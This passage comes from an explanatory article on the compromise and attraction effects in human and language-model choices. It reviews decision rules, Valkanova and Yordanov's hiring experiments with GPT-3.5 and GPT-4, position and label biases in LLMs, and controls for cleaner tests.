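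Under this rule, the target's lead is only about 0.01 with a decoy at (2, 7), but 0.05 at (1, 8) and 0.15 at (0, 9). Loss weighting gives the same lead in all three cases, so an experiment with decoys at several distances could help tell the two rules apart. Dumbalska and colleagues note that their map appears consistent with stronger effects from more distant decoys.

### Why adding up ranks is not enough

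All the formulas above use the size of the gaps between options. A simpler chooser might notice only which option is first, second or last on each attribute. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) proves that adding up these ranks can produce the attraction effect but can never make the middle option the most popular.

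Their rule gives an option one point for coming last on an attribute, two for coming next to last, and so on. It multiplies the points by the attention the attribute gets and adds the results across attributes. The totals determine the choice probabilities, and any probability left over goes to choosing nothing.

If both skills get equal attention, the nurses in the original pair tie at three points each, because each is first on one skill and last on the other. When the attraction decoy (2, 5) is added, the target, (3, 6), is second on clinical decision-making and first on patient care, for 2 + 3 = 5 points. The competitor, (6, 3), is first on clinical decision-making and last on patient care, for 3 + 1 = 4. The tie breaks because the decoy ranks between the two nurses on patient care but below both on clinical decision-making.

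With the extreme decoy (1, 8), the points are 3 + 1 for (6, 3), 2 + 2 for (3, 6) and 1 + 3 for (1, 8), so all three candidates tie at four. Giving one skill more attention than the other doesn't help the middle candidate, (3, 6). If the two skills have weights a and b, the extremes get 3a + b and a + 3b. The middle candidate gets 2a + 2b, which is halfway between them, so it can never beat both.

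Gaining share is an easier test than being the most popular option, but the rule still fails it on the absolute measure, because the target's own share always falls when the extreme decoy is added. The target's relative share can rise slightly, for example from 44% to 46% if clinical decision-making has a weight of 1 and patient care a weight of 0.5. But if (8, 1) is added instead, which makes (6, 3) the middle option, the relative share of (6, 3) falls, so the rule has no general tendency to favour the middle.

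Basu Mallik and colleagues point to a remedy, transforming the ranks so that each step up is worth less than the one before. If last, second and first place are worth 0, 2 and 3 points, the middle candidate gets 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme gets 3 + 0 = 3. In the original pair, with 0 and 2 points available, the candidates still tie.

Doubling the weight of losses favours the middle candidate only because the rule takes account of how large the losses are. If it only counted wins and losses, all three nurses would tie at 2 − 4 = −2, because each wins two comparisons and loses two across the two skills.

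*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attraction effect as the influence of one other option on the target's value, and the compromise effect as a joint influence of the two extremes, beyond what each contributes separately. Transformed ranks work like this, but the loss-weighting example shows that the compromise effect doesn't require a joint influence, since the target's score of −5 is the sum of −3 from one rival and −2 from the other.

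In all of these successful rules, an option's score depends on how it compares with the others on offer, and a large weakness lowers the score more than an equally large strength raises it. A fixed preference for balanced options would not be enough to produce the effect, since (6, 3) and (3, 6) are equally balanced in every choice set.

### What people can learn from the menu

In a shop, the added option may bear on how good the others are, though the explanations so far treat it as irrelevant. *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (Wernerfelt, 1995) assumes fully rational consumers and still derives a decision rule that can favour the middle option.

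*Extending Compromise Effect Models* summarises the premises: consumers are unsure how much they value particular attribute levels but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's, and they use the products on offer to infer what other people want.

Someone buying hiking boots may not know how much waterproofing they need, but may know that they hike about as much as most people. If a shop sells two pairs, the buyer cannot tell which is meant for an average hiker. If the shop also sells a much more expensive pair, the buyer can infer that the middle one probably suits an average hiker. The third pair changes the buyer's beliefs about which boots suit them, but not their underlying preferences.

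Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, shows that such inferences can remain reasonable when sellers choose their product lines strategically. The range on sale gives less informed consumers useful information. According to the paper, firms may respond to these inferences by introducing "premium loss leaders", expensive products of excessively high quality.

In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer tried to measure how much of the effect comes from inference. They asked people where they thought the available products lay on a line combining price and quality, and calculated the context effect that these beliefs alone would produce. For the products they used, inference accounted for two-thirds of the average effect. This suggests that much of the effect in shopping experiments may be reasonable, though a third remains unexplained.

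Other experiments also suggest that inference is not the whole explanation. The middle camera gained just as much share when everyone had already looked through the same five cameras. Simonson told students the range of each attribute across the whole market, such as 6 to 98 functions for calculators, and still found an effect. This result weakens the inference account but does not rule it out, because a range does not show what most buyers prefer.

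Simonson and Tversky found a related effect of past options. Participants chose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs, where taking one more coupon meant giving up $10. Of those who had earlier seen coupons trade for $5 each, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had seen them trade for $15. This is hard to explain as learning, because participants could hardly have learned from the earlier gifts what a coupon was worth to them. The result shows that context can influence people even when it carries little useful information, though it is not itself a compromise effect.

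Whether the compromise effect is irrational depends on what the chooser knows. A shopper who learns from the range of products on sale can violate IIA, and even regularity, without making a mistake. Learning from the options is less useful in an experiment, where a researcher has picked them to test a theory. It is even harder to justify for a recruiter told to weight both skills equally, because the recruiter learns nothing about those weights from a new applicant.

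Uncertainty about one's own preferences may also justify the compromise effect. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) shows that some models of the effect follow from principles of rational choice under risk. In the table of shortfalls above, if each skill is equally likely to be the one that matters, every candidate has an average shortfall of 2.5 years. The middle candidate's shortfall varies least, so a cautious recruiter might prefer it. But this recruiter measures each candidate against the best one available, so the preference can change with the choice set. With fixed beliefs and a fixed attitude to risk, each candidate would have a fixed value, and adding (1, 8) could not break the tie between the other two.

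The recruiter loses nothing by choosing applicant (3, 6) over an equally good applicant (6, 3), but this hurts applicant (6, 3), whose chances drop because someone else applied.

### Feelings, attention or only comparison

Simonson's account is about people who worry about criticism and want to feel that they chose well. But the safest choice can be calculated without any such worry. Any procedure that finds each option's worst shortfall and picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest will select (3, 6).

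Loss aversion may be an emotion in people, but the nurse example represents it as a number greater than one that multiplies each disadvantage. The result is the same whether that number comes from fear of loss or from something else.

Trueblood and colleagues' model depends on limited attention. Its compromise effect comes from the random order and length of the comparisons, so this mechanism would not produce the effect in a chooser who made all the comparisons at once with fixed weights. The inference explanation requires beliefs about why these particular options are on offer, but not feelings or limited attention.

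Explanations based on scaled values and transformed ranks require the least of the chooser, who only has to compare each option with the rest of the set and give less credit for a large advantage than they deduct for an equally large disadvantage. Such basic comparisons are plausibly enough, since some very simple organisms are sensitive to added options. Trueblood and colleagues list honeybees, hummingbirds and slime moulds among the species that show the attraction effect, though those studies did not test whether the same species favour a middle option.

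## The hiring experiment that found the effect in GPT-4

If very simple comparisons are enough to favour a middle option, a language model might favour one too. The first report that the compromise effect differs between versions of a language model came from an experiment on the attraction effect. Valkanova and Yordanov tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show that effect when choosing whom to hire, and they discuss the compromise effect in only one paragraph of their results. They published the work in November 2024 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

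In 1996, Scott Highhouse was the first to find that people show the attraction effect when hiring. He asked participants to choose among three candidates based on their interviews and past performance at work.

Valkanova and Yordanov list several ways a clearly worse candidate could end up on a model's shortlist. A company's files may contain an old CV alongside the same person's new one, or an automatic search may return applicants who don't fit the job. An applicant could also submit a second, weaker CV for an invented person to make the real one look better. A compromise decoy can appear without any such accident or trick, because real applicants often have very different strengths.

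### The recruiter prompt

Valkanova and Yordanov asked each model to act as an experienced and fair recruiter who judges candidates only on their skills and professional experience. They named a job and two "EQUALLY" important qualifications, and asked for someone with extensive expertise in both. They then listed the candidates and told the model to answer with only one letter.

The request for expertise in both skills could reasonably count against a candidate like (1, 8), who has a serious weakness. But it gives no reason to prefer (3, 6) to (6, 3).

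The six occupations include office and manual jobs, and both male-dominated and female-dominated ones.

| Occupation | First qualification | Second qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | clinical decision-making, years | patient care, years |
| Full-stack developer | frontend development, years | backend development, years |
| Welder | metal inert gas welding, years | tungsten inert gas welding, years |
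| House cleaner | residential cleaning, years | special event cleaning, years |
| Mechanical engineer | degree in mechanical engineering | computer-aided design, years |
| Social psychologist | degree in social psychology | counselling, years |

Candidates have 1 to 8 years of experience, and their degrees range from a certificate through bachelor's, master's and PhD to postdoc. Each candidate's values are the same across occupations of the same type. The last row of the next table shows the two decoys that Valkanova and Yordanov name as examples of the compromise effect.

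| Candidate | Jobs with two skills in years | Jobs with a degree and a skill in years |
|---|---|---|
| Target | (3, 6) | (PhD, 3) |
| Competitor | (6, 3) | (Bachelor, 6) |
| Attraction decoy | (2, 5) | (Master, 2) |
| Compromise decoy | (1, 8) | (Postdoc, 2) |

The degree-based jobs lack the symmetry of (3, 6) and (6, 3), and whether a PhD makes up for three fewer years of experience is a matter of judgement.

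### Measuring the bias

The measure of bias is the absolute one, the change in the target's own share:

bias = P(target | target, competitor, decoy) − P(target | target, competitor)

This measure is much stricter for a compromise decoy than for an attraction decoy, because a compromise decoy can win choices on its merits. If all three candidates are equally strong, Luce's rule predicts that adding the decoy will cut the target's share from 50% to 33%, a bias of −17 points. The decoy therefore has to shift many choices from the competitor to the target before the bias becomes positive.

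Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the shares over all six listing orders, in which each candidate appeared twice under each of the letters A, B and C.

The decoy's effect varied widely with the order in which the candidates were listed. When the target came first, the competitor second and the attraction decoy third, adding the decoy consistently lowered the target's share of GPT-3.5's choices, even though the average over all six orders rose. In a given order, GPT-4 often chose the same candidate nearly every time. For the nursing job, when the order was decoy, competitor, target, adding the attraction decoy raised the target's share from almost zero to almost 100%. Each order counts for a sixth of the average, so this order alone added about 17 points to the measured bias.

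Later work supports the decision to vary the order. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found strong order effects in several models that compared résumés, including a bias towards the option in the middle of the list.

Valkanova and Yordanov read GPT-3.5's shares from its token probabilities, but had to estimate GPT-4's shares from 600 sampled answers per choice set. The GPT-4 model was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. Sampling adds some noise to its results, but should not create a compromise effect, because sampling at temperature 1 estimates the same token probabilities.

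### The attraction effect

With the standard attraction decoy, the target's share rose in all six occupations for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4 it rose significantly in five, and the average rise was larger than for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 showed no significant change for the mechanical engineer, but the target's share did rise significantly when Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy for that job a PhD, the same degree as the target.

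These significance tests apply only to GPT-4, because GPT-3.5's shares contain no sampling error. They show that the changes in the 600 answers were too large to be due to chance, but they don't test whether a slightly different prompt would give the same result.

In a few cases, the target's share was not close to 50% before the decoy appeared. Valkanova and Yordanov suggest that the models may have been too inaccurate or had some other bias, or that the prompt may have needed more work. The order of the two qualifications may have mattered, but they did not test this. An uneven starting share makes the size of the decoy's effect harder to compare between jobs, since a target that starts at 90% can gain at most ten percentage points.

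Valkanova and Yordanov also varied the candidates' gender by replacing "their" with "his" or "her". GPT-3.5 showed the attraction effect only when the decoy had the same gender as the target. In two occupations, adding a male decoy made GPT-3.5 choose a female target less often, although she was better than him on both qualifications. GPT-4 showed no significant overall difference between male and female decoys, but the results varied a good deal between occupations. They ran these tests with the attraction decoy only, so the results do not show whether gender also changes the compromise effect.

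### Moving the decoy across the map

The compromise finding comes from the next experiment, in which Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy every possible combination of values. There were 64 combinations for jobs with two skills measured in years and 40 for jobs that involve a degree. For each model and occupation, they mapped the bias for each combination, using red for positive bias and blue for negative.

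Many of these positions would make the decoy the best candidate. Valkanova and Yordanov kept such candidates in the list but said they lacked the valid work permit the job required. They call such a candidate a *phantom decoy*. As with Simonson's unavailable apartments, the model can compare the other options with it but should not choose it. On the maps, every decoy to the right of the line through the target and competitor is a phantom.

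For the nursing job, this leaves 34 positions for an eligible decoy, excluding those of the target and competitor. The table groups these positions by their relation to the other two candidates and gives the pattern Valkanova and Yordanov report for each group.

| Decoy's position | Number of positions | Example | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated by the target only | 8 | (2, 5) | rises |
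| Dominated by the competitor only | 8 | (5, 2) | falls |
| Dominated by both | 9 | (2, 2) | changes little |
| Extreme, with the target in the middle | 3 | (1, 8) | rises, more clearly in GPT-4 |
| Extreme, with the competitor in the middle | 3 | (8, 1) | no result described |
| Between the target and competitor | 3 | (4, 5) | falls markedly |

The first three rows match earlier findings in people. Phantom decoys that were better than the target also tended to raise the target's share, but less consistently.

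The attraction effect also depended on the type of qualification. When both qualifications were measured in years, the effect was strongest for decoys that were worse than the target on both. When one was a degree, it was strongest for decoys with the same degree as the target. Valkanova and Yordanov found something similar with gender in GPT-3.5, and they suggest that a decoy works best when it is easy to compare with the target.

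GPT-3.5's bias was concentrated in a small part of the map, while GPT-4's was more spread out and varied more in size, so a wider range of added candidates could change whom GPT-4 hired.

### What the maps show about compromise

Valkanova and Yordanov report "strong indications" of the compromise effect in GPT-4 and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. The target's share rose when the third candidate was (1, 8) in jobs with two skills, or (Postdoc, 2) in jobs with a degree. They say the target has the most balanced qualifications in these sets, though (3, 6) is no more balanced than (6, 3).

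For (1, 8), the target's own share rose even though the newcomer was eligible and just as strong. The camera experiment could not establish such a rise for people.

Whether (Postdoc, 2) was a phantom is less clear because the paper describes phantom decoys in two ways. In one, a decoy is a phantom if it is superior to the target or the competitor. Both have more experience than a postdoc with 2 years, so this candidate is superior to neither and would be eligible. But on the maps, every decoy to the right of the line is a phantom. If the degrees are evenly spaced, the line reaches the postdoc level at 1.5 years, so (Postdoc, 2) is just to its right. If this candidate had no permit, the model should not have chosen them, and the target could have gained share more easily.

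Valkanova and Yordanov also made the decoy the middle option, with the most balanced qualifications of the three candidates and neither of the others dominating it. The target's share fell markedly. They take this as a sign that the decoy itself benefited from being the compromise.

This second result is weaker evidence than the first. A new candidate as good as the other two should take choices from both of them, and Luce's rule predicts a fall of 17 points even without a compromise effect. A decoy at (4, 5) is also more similar to the target than to the competitor, so the similarity effect could lower the target's share further. The result would show a compromise effect only if the decoy won more choices in the middle than an equally good candidate would at one end, and the paper does not report the decoy's share.

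The compromise finding's main weakness is that it rests on reading the maps. Valkanova and Yordanov do not give the size of the effect in either model, test its significance, or say in how many of the six occupations it appeared. Nor do they test whether the effect was significantly larger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. A map with 64 positions will probably contain a few strong colours by chance, at least for GPT-4, whose shares come from samples. A pattern that repeats in neighbouring positions and across occupations would be much harder to explain by chance, but the paper describes such regularity only for the maps as a whole, not for the compromise positions.

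Dumbalska and colleagues, whose map of human choices Valkanova and Yordanov cite, did run such a test. They marked out the regions of the map where each kind of decoy should work and averaged the relative shares within each region. They compared the compromise decoys that should favour one house with those that should favour the other. The difference was more than six times its standard error across 189 people. This comparison also removes any general preference for one house, because it affects both sides equally.

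A similar test for GPT-4 would compare the target's relative share when the decoy is at (1, 8) with its share when the decoy is at (8, 1). The test would work even if the model slightly preferred one of the two skills. But with six occupations, it could detect only a fairly large or consistent effect.

A later paper, *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025), also reports a compromise effect in several GPT models, which gives the finding some support.

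### Warning the model

Valkanova and Yordanov then tried to remove the attraction effect by adding a long warning to the instructions. The warning defined attraction decoys and phantom decoys, and gave an example with three applicants for a job as a German and English interpreter. In the same warning, they advised the model to set its criteria before looking at the candidates, compare them in pairs, ignore any who were ineligible or clearly worse than another, and take its time.

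The warning did not significantly change the average bias of either model. In GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the attraction effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, but slightly increased it for the other occupations.

The experiment shows that the warning was unreliable, but the warning may still have had an effect, because the test could easily have missed a useful reduction. The test compared only six occupations at a 1% significance level, so the average change had to be about four times its standard error to be significant. The observed changes were 1.42 times the standard error for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 times for GPT-4.

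The model also had little opportunity to follow the advice. It had to answer with a single letter, so it could not write out comparisons between pairs of candidates or take more time over a difficult choice.

In a separate test, Valkanova and Yordanov used four descriptions of the recruiter's role. In the shortest, they told the model only that it was an expert recruiter. In the other three, they asked for fairness or impartiality and told the model to consider only skills and experience, and in the longest they added more about avoiding subjective bias. The choice of description did not significantly change the attraction effect in either model.

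The researchers did not test the warning or the role descriptions on the compromise effect. Some of the advice would not help anyway, because a recruiter who ignores clearly worse candidates will discard (2, 5) but not (1, 8), who has the most patient care experience. Comparing candidates in pairs might help more, because (3, 6) and (6, 3) should tie when the recruiter compares them without the third. A warning against the compromise effect would have to state that being in the middle does not make a candidate better.

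### Limits of the experiment

Valkanova and Yordanov describe their setup as minimal. Two or three candidates compete for a job with two qualifications, which resembles the last stage of hiring more than the first. Real CVs contain many more qualifications, and some are hard to compare. The simple design makes it easier to isolate a context effect and compare the results with earlier experiments, but the effect might be weaker, stronger or absent when a model reads full applications.

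Six occupations are also too few to show that the attraction effect appears in every job or to identify the kinds of jobs where it is strongest. Valkanova and Yordanov varied the role description and the warning, but not other features of the prompt, such as its formatting.

Valkanova and Yordanov tested only two models, both from OpenAI, and caution that others may respond differently depending on their preference tuning. They did not ask the models to reason step by step before answering, so their results describe only immediate choices. They cite *Instructed to Bias*, in which Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had already studied the attraction effect in models that chose between products.

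Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment on the same models through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of September 28, 2026 for the GPT-3.5 version and two dates, in March and October 2026, for the GPT-4 version. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either model as an upcoming shutdown. Valkanova and Yordanov have published their code, so others can run the same choice sets on newer models.

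## What counts as a balanced option

Valkanova and Yordanov describe the compromise effect as a gain for the candidate with "the most balanced set of qualifications". An option can be balanced in at least four senses, and a model might favour an option that is balanced in any of them.

| Sense | What makes the option balanced | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Middle option | Its attribute values lie between those of the others | (3, 6) beside (6, 3) and (1, 8) |
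| Even option | Its own attribute values are equal or nearly equal | (5, 5) in any set |
| Middle-listed option | It comes between the others in the list | The second of three candidates |
| Moderately worded option | Its description sounds moderate | "Maybe" beside "Yes" and "No" |

A compromise effect occurs only when an option is chosen more often because it has become the middle option. The other three preferences can look like a compromise effect when the same option is balanced in several senses. For example, a mid-priced camera often comes in the middle of the list and may also be called the "standard" model.

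### Even across attributes

People like options with equal ratings on two qualities, sometimes more than they like middle options. In *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, Chernev (2004) asked 360 students to choose among cordless phones, wines and sunscreens. Each product had ratings for two qualities on the same scale, such as points out of 100, and all the options cost the same. Some sets contained an option with two equal ratings, either in the middle of the set or at one end.

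The even option, whose ratings were equal, got between 57% and 60% of the choices whatever its position. A middle option with unequal ratings got 44% when no rival was even, but only 21% when a rival was. In a second experiment, reported in *Context Effects without a Context* (Chernev, 2005), 429 students chose MP3 players and handheld organisers, with similar results. The even option got 52% to 63%. An uneven middle option got 47% or 48% without an even rival, and 26% or 31% with one.

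Chernev argues that people prefer balanced options because a shared scale lets them compare an option's two values with each other, as well as with the values of other options. If so, the preference should also appear when there are only two options, and so no middle one.

Both of the nurses' skills are measured in years, so a model could compare them this way. This is harder for the mechanical engineers, because a degree has no obvious equivalent in years of experience.

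An experimenter can separate a preference for the middle option from a preference for equal scores by putting the candidate with equal scores at one end of the range. Suppose a model first chooses between candidates scored (5, 5) and (6, 4), then chooses again with (8, 2) added. The middle option is now (6, 4), but (5, 5) is still the only candidate with equal scores. A gain in share for (6, 4) would be a compromise effect, whereas a large share for (5, 5) in both sets would show only that the model tends to choose candidates with equal scores.

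### Evenness in the hiring sets

The next table compares the nurses in three ways. It includes a newcomer, (4, 5), who is more even than either original candidate.

| Candidate | Total years | Gap between the skills | Years in the weaker skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 6) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 8) | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| (4, 5) | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The target, (3, 6), and the competitor, (6, 3), tie on all three measures. They would tie under any fixed rule that treats the two skills alike, because swapping a candidate's two numbers would not change the score. So if adding the candidate (1, 8) makes the model more likely to choose the target over the competitor, its choice must depend on which candidates are in the set, as it does under the loss-weighting rule.

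A fixed rule can easily explain Valkanova and Yordanov's other observation, that the target loses share to a more balanced newcomer. The prompt asks for expertise in both skills, so a recruiter could reasonably judge each candidate by their weaker skill. On that measure, (4, 5) is the best of the three. Even (4, 4), who has a year less in total, would beat both original candidates.

The softmax formula shows how large the fall could be. Suppose each candidate's score is the number of years in their weaker skill, and the temperature is 1. Adding (4, 5) cuts the target's share from 50% to 21%, and the newcomer gets 58%. Adding (1, 8) instead cuts it only to 47%. This rule predicts the fall that Valkanova and Yordanov saw with a more even newcomer, but not the rise they saw with (1, 8). This is a further reason to treat the fall as the weaker evidence.

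A better test would keep (4, 5) in both sets and change the other two options. With (6, 3) and (3, 6), it is the middle option. With (3, 6) and (2, 7), it is at one end. The weaker-skill rule predicts that a model will choose it 58% of the time in the middle and 67% at the end, because the rule scores (2, 7) lower than (6, 3). If a model chose (4, 5) more often when it was in the middle, this rule could not explain the result.

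### The middle of the list

Some models favour the second option in a list of three. Yin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. For each of four professions, they chose three résumés of similar quality at each of four quality levels. They showed the models each trio in all six orders and asked for the strongest candidate. Each model made 960 choices at each temperature.

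Every résumé appeared equally often in each position, so a model with no preference for a position would pick the résumé in the middle a third of the time, even if one résumé was better than the others. The table shows how often each model picked the résumé in the middle at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Best résumés | Second level | Third level | Weakest résumés |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 86% | 92% | 82% |
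| Claude 3 Haiku | 20% | 47% | 36% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 15% | 38% | 35% |

GPT-4o-mini strongly preferred the middle position at three levels, but chose the first résumé 90% of the time when all three résumés were excellent. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle position most often at only one level, and its choices there did not differ significantly from an even split. Llama 3 8B never chose the middle position most often.

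The models also chose a colour for a child's room from sets of three, with 240 choices per set at each temperature. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle-listed colour 83% of the time when the options were three shades of off-white. Claude 3 Haiku picked it 69% of the time when the options were black, hot pink and brown.

None of this is a compromise effect, because the option listed second had the middle attribute values no more often than the others did. But an experimenter could easily mistake it for one. If the nurses are always listed as (6, 3), (3, 6) and (1, 8), a model like GPT-4o-mini may choose (3, 6) only because it comes second.

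Yin and colleagues say that nobody had reported this preference for the middle place in people or in models, but that seems to be wrong, at least for people. *Position-based beliefs* reports that shoppers choose products in the centre of a display more often because they assume the most popular products are there.

Yin and colleagues also tested a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, but only with pairs of colours. It chose the first colour 91% of the time for the most suitable pair and the second colour 98% of the time for the least suitable pair. This shows a strong order effect, but a test with pairs can't show whether the model favours the middle position.

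### Letters and moderate words

The models in those tests answered with a name or a colour, so a bias towards certain letters could not have affected their answers. The models Valkanova and Yordanov tested had to answer with A, B or C.

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines how six models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set of science questions, C was the right answer 27% of the time, but two versions of Llama 2 chose it 42% and 43% of the time. The smallest version chose A 57% of the time and never chose D. Across six sets of questions, most models chose B or C too often.

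Those two letters usually come in the middle of a list of four, so the researchers tested letter and position separately. One test reversed the letters but left the answers in place, and the other reversed the order of the answers but let each keep its letter. On the science questions, GPT-3.5 changed 16% of its answers in the letter test and 20% in the order test, so both mattered.

Newer models have similar habits. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose at random. They asked each question 50 times with reasoning turned off. When the four options were empty, most of the models favoured C. In a hiring set of three, that preference would help the last candidate rather than the middle one.

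The researchers also replaced the usual labels with Greek letters. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose γ 86% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 72%. The researchers suggest this is because γ is common in scientific writing. But γ, like C, is the third letter of its alphabet, so its position in the list could also explain the result if the letters were in their usual order.

When the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", the models tended to favour "Maybe". This may reflect a bias toward moderate wording, or toward that particular word. A test of the compromise effect would first offer "Yes" and "Maybe", then add "No" and check whether the models chose "Maybe" more often.

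Chernev also distinguishes even options from options that a seller calls "average" or "medium". These words describe a product relative to what is normal for its kind, whereas a product rated (69, 69) is even whether or not 69 is a normal score.

"Compromise" can also refer to the aims an answer serves. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) asks models to write a third answer to a moral dilemma that keeps at least one moral aim from each of the two existing answers. A model might prefer this answer because it serves more aims, just as a recruiter might prefer (4, 5) because it has no serious weakness. That would be a good reason to choose the new option, but it would not be evidence that an existing option was chosen more often because it became the middle one.

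### What averaging over orders removes

Averaging over all six orders works well if a position in the list gives every candidate the same advantage. It works less well if the advantage depends on which candidate holds that position. The invented shares below show both cases for three equally good candidates.

In the constant case, the candidate that comes second gets 60% of the choices, and the other two get 20% each. In the interaction case, the target gets 60% when it comes second, but otherwise each candidate gets a third. Each row averages the two orders that put the target in that row's position.

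| Target's place | Constant: target | Constant: competitor | Interaction: target | Interaction: competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| Second | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Third | 20% | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 42% | 29% |

Averaging removes the constant advantage, but with the interaction, the target still leads the competitor by 13 points. This average suggests a general preference for the target, although the target leads only when it comes second. Reporting the shares for each place would show this.

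Real models show interactions of this kind. When Rajput and colleagues added a category similar to the wrong answer, the log odds moved towards the right answer by 0.18 when the new category came first in the list and by 0.10 when it came last. From an even split, these shifts would raise the right answer's share to about 54% and 52%. An unrelated category had little average effect on the odds wherever it came in the list.

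Yin and colleagues found that the position a model favours changes with the quality of the options, so adding a weak option might also change which position the model prefers, even if the model never picks that option.

Averaging can also hide a preference. At a temperature of 0, the three models in the colour experiment chose almost entirely by position in the list, so each colour in a pair was chosen about half the time. Yin and colleagues also gathered 600 answers for each of 12 pairs at a temperature of 1. Eight pairs showed a significant preference, the largest being 65% to 35%. An average share of 50% can therefore mean either that the model has no preference or that the order of the list is overriding one.

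### Controls for a clean test

A clean test should compare the mirrored decoys, (1, 8) and (8, 1), and vary which skill comes first in each candidate's description. The table shows which of the two original candidates each kind of preference would favour.

| Decoy | Skill named first | Compromise effect | Liking for patient care | Liking for the skill named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | Clinical decision-making | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | (6, 3) |
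| (1, 8) | Patient care | (3, 6) | (3, 6) | (3, 6) |
| (8, 1) | Clinical decision-making | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | (6, 3) |
| (8, 1) | Patient care | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | (3, 6) |

Only the compromise effect changes sides when the decoy does. Testing six orders of the candidates for each row takes 24 prompts with three candidates, plus four with only the original pair. Models that give different answers to the same prompt also need repeat runs, which Rajput and colleagues used to separate real shifts from noise.

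Tests with products need an extra precaution because a model may have read about the famous experiments during training. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which tests models that imitate individual people, uses new choice sets for this reason.

Mirrored decoys don't rule out one other explanation. A decoy candidate with 8 years of patient care might lead the model to give that skill more weight. This would help (3, 6) against (6, 3) even if being in the middle gave it no advantage. The mirrored decoy, (8, 1), would instead draw attention to clinical decision-making and help (6, 3).

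A baseline share near one half helps rule out a change in skill weights as the reason (3, 6) gains share. Suppose the model scores each candidate by a weighted sum of years in each skill and picks higher-scoring candidates more often. For any weights, (3, 6) scores between (6, 3) and (1, 8). One of these rivals therefore scores at least as high as (3, 6), so (3, 6) can never get more than half of the choices. If it starts at 50%, changing the weights cannot raise its share.

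A change in the weights can raise the share of (3, 6) if that share starts low. Suppose patient care has a weight of 0.3 and clinical decision-making has a weight of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the softmax formula gives (3, 6) a 23% share in the original pair. If adding (1, 8) raises the weight of patient care to 0.55, that share rises to 34%. This looks like a compromise effect on the absolute measure, but (1, 8) gets a larger share, 41%.

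## Other tests of how added options change model choices

At least two studies besides the hiring experiment have tested language models for the compromise effect, and their results conflict. Other researchers have tested more broadly whether adding an option changes a model's choices among the original options.

### Two direct tests

Xie and colleagues report that several GPT models consistently showed the attraction, similarity, compromise and repulsion effects. They also asked the models for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use chatbots than asking for a one-letter answer. These responses depended on the available options too.

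The result is hard to evaluate because the conference proceedings contain only a one-page abstract. The abstract does not name the GPT models or describe the options, and it reports the effects only "qualitatively", so their size is unknown. It also does not specify whether the middle option gained on the absolute measure or only on the relative one. The study is therefore a second report of the effect in OpenAI's models, but it provides no estimate to compare with the first.

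In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got a different result with *digital twins*, language models that imitate particular people. To create each twin, they gave a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to respond as that person would.

In one of the 19 studies, 501 people and their twins each made three imaginary purchases. One was a choice between two products, another included an attraction decoy, and the third included a compromise decoy. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, described by price and quality. The table shows how each decoy changed the log odds of choosing the target, as coefficients from a statistical model. A positive number means the decoy made people or twins more likely to choose the target.

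| Effect | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 0.18 (p = 0.01) | −0.24 (p = 0.10) |
| Compromise | 0.06 (p = 0.38) | −0.54 (p < 0.001) |

The researchers coded the pair as −1 and the set with the decoy as 1, so the full change is twice the coefficient. The compromise decoy cut the twins' odds of choosing the target by about two-thirds.

This looks like a reversed compromise effect, but it could have a simpler cause. The twins' odds of choosing the target were about 18 times those of people. If a person had a 50% chance of choosing the target, the twin would have about a 95% chance. If an extreme decoy then took 10% of the choices, drawn proportionally from the other two options as IIA requires, the target's share would fall from 95% to 85.5%, which would also cut its odds to about a third. A change of this size can therefore occur without violating IIA. The relative measure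 would distinguish between these explanations, but Peng and colleagues analysed only whether each chooser picked the target.

The twins' share also started high, so neither decoy could raise it much. The people in the study did not show a compromise effect either, so the products may have been poorly suited to producing one. In an unplanned analysis, the effect appeared among people who took longer to choose, which fits the earlier finding that it grows with decision time.

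A model may also choose differently when it acts as a person's twin than when it has no one to imitate. The researchers list "hyper-rationality" among the ways twins distort human behaviour, so a twin may show weaker context effects than the person it imitates.

Both studies date from 2025, so they do not cover models from 2026. The protocol for *Do large language models reproduce human context effects in consumer choice?* describes a test that would give people and models identical choices and repeat the comparison as new models come out. Its website shows only placeholder numbers because the researchers have not yet collected any data.

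### Adding a compromise to a moral dilemma

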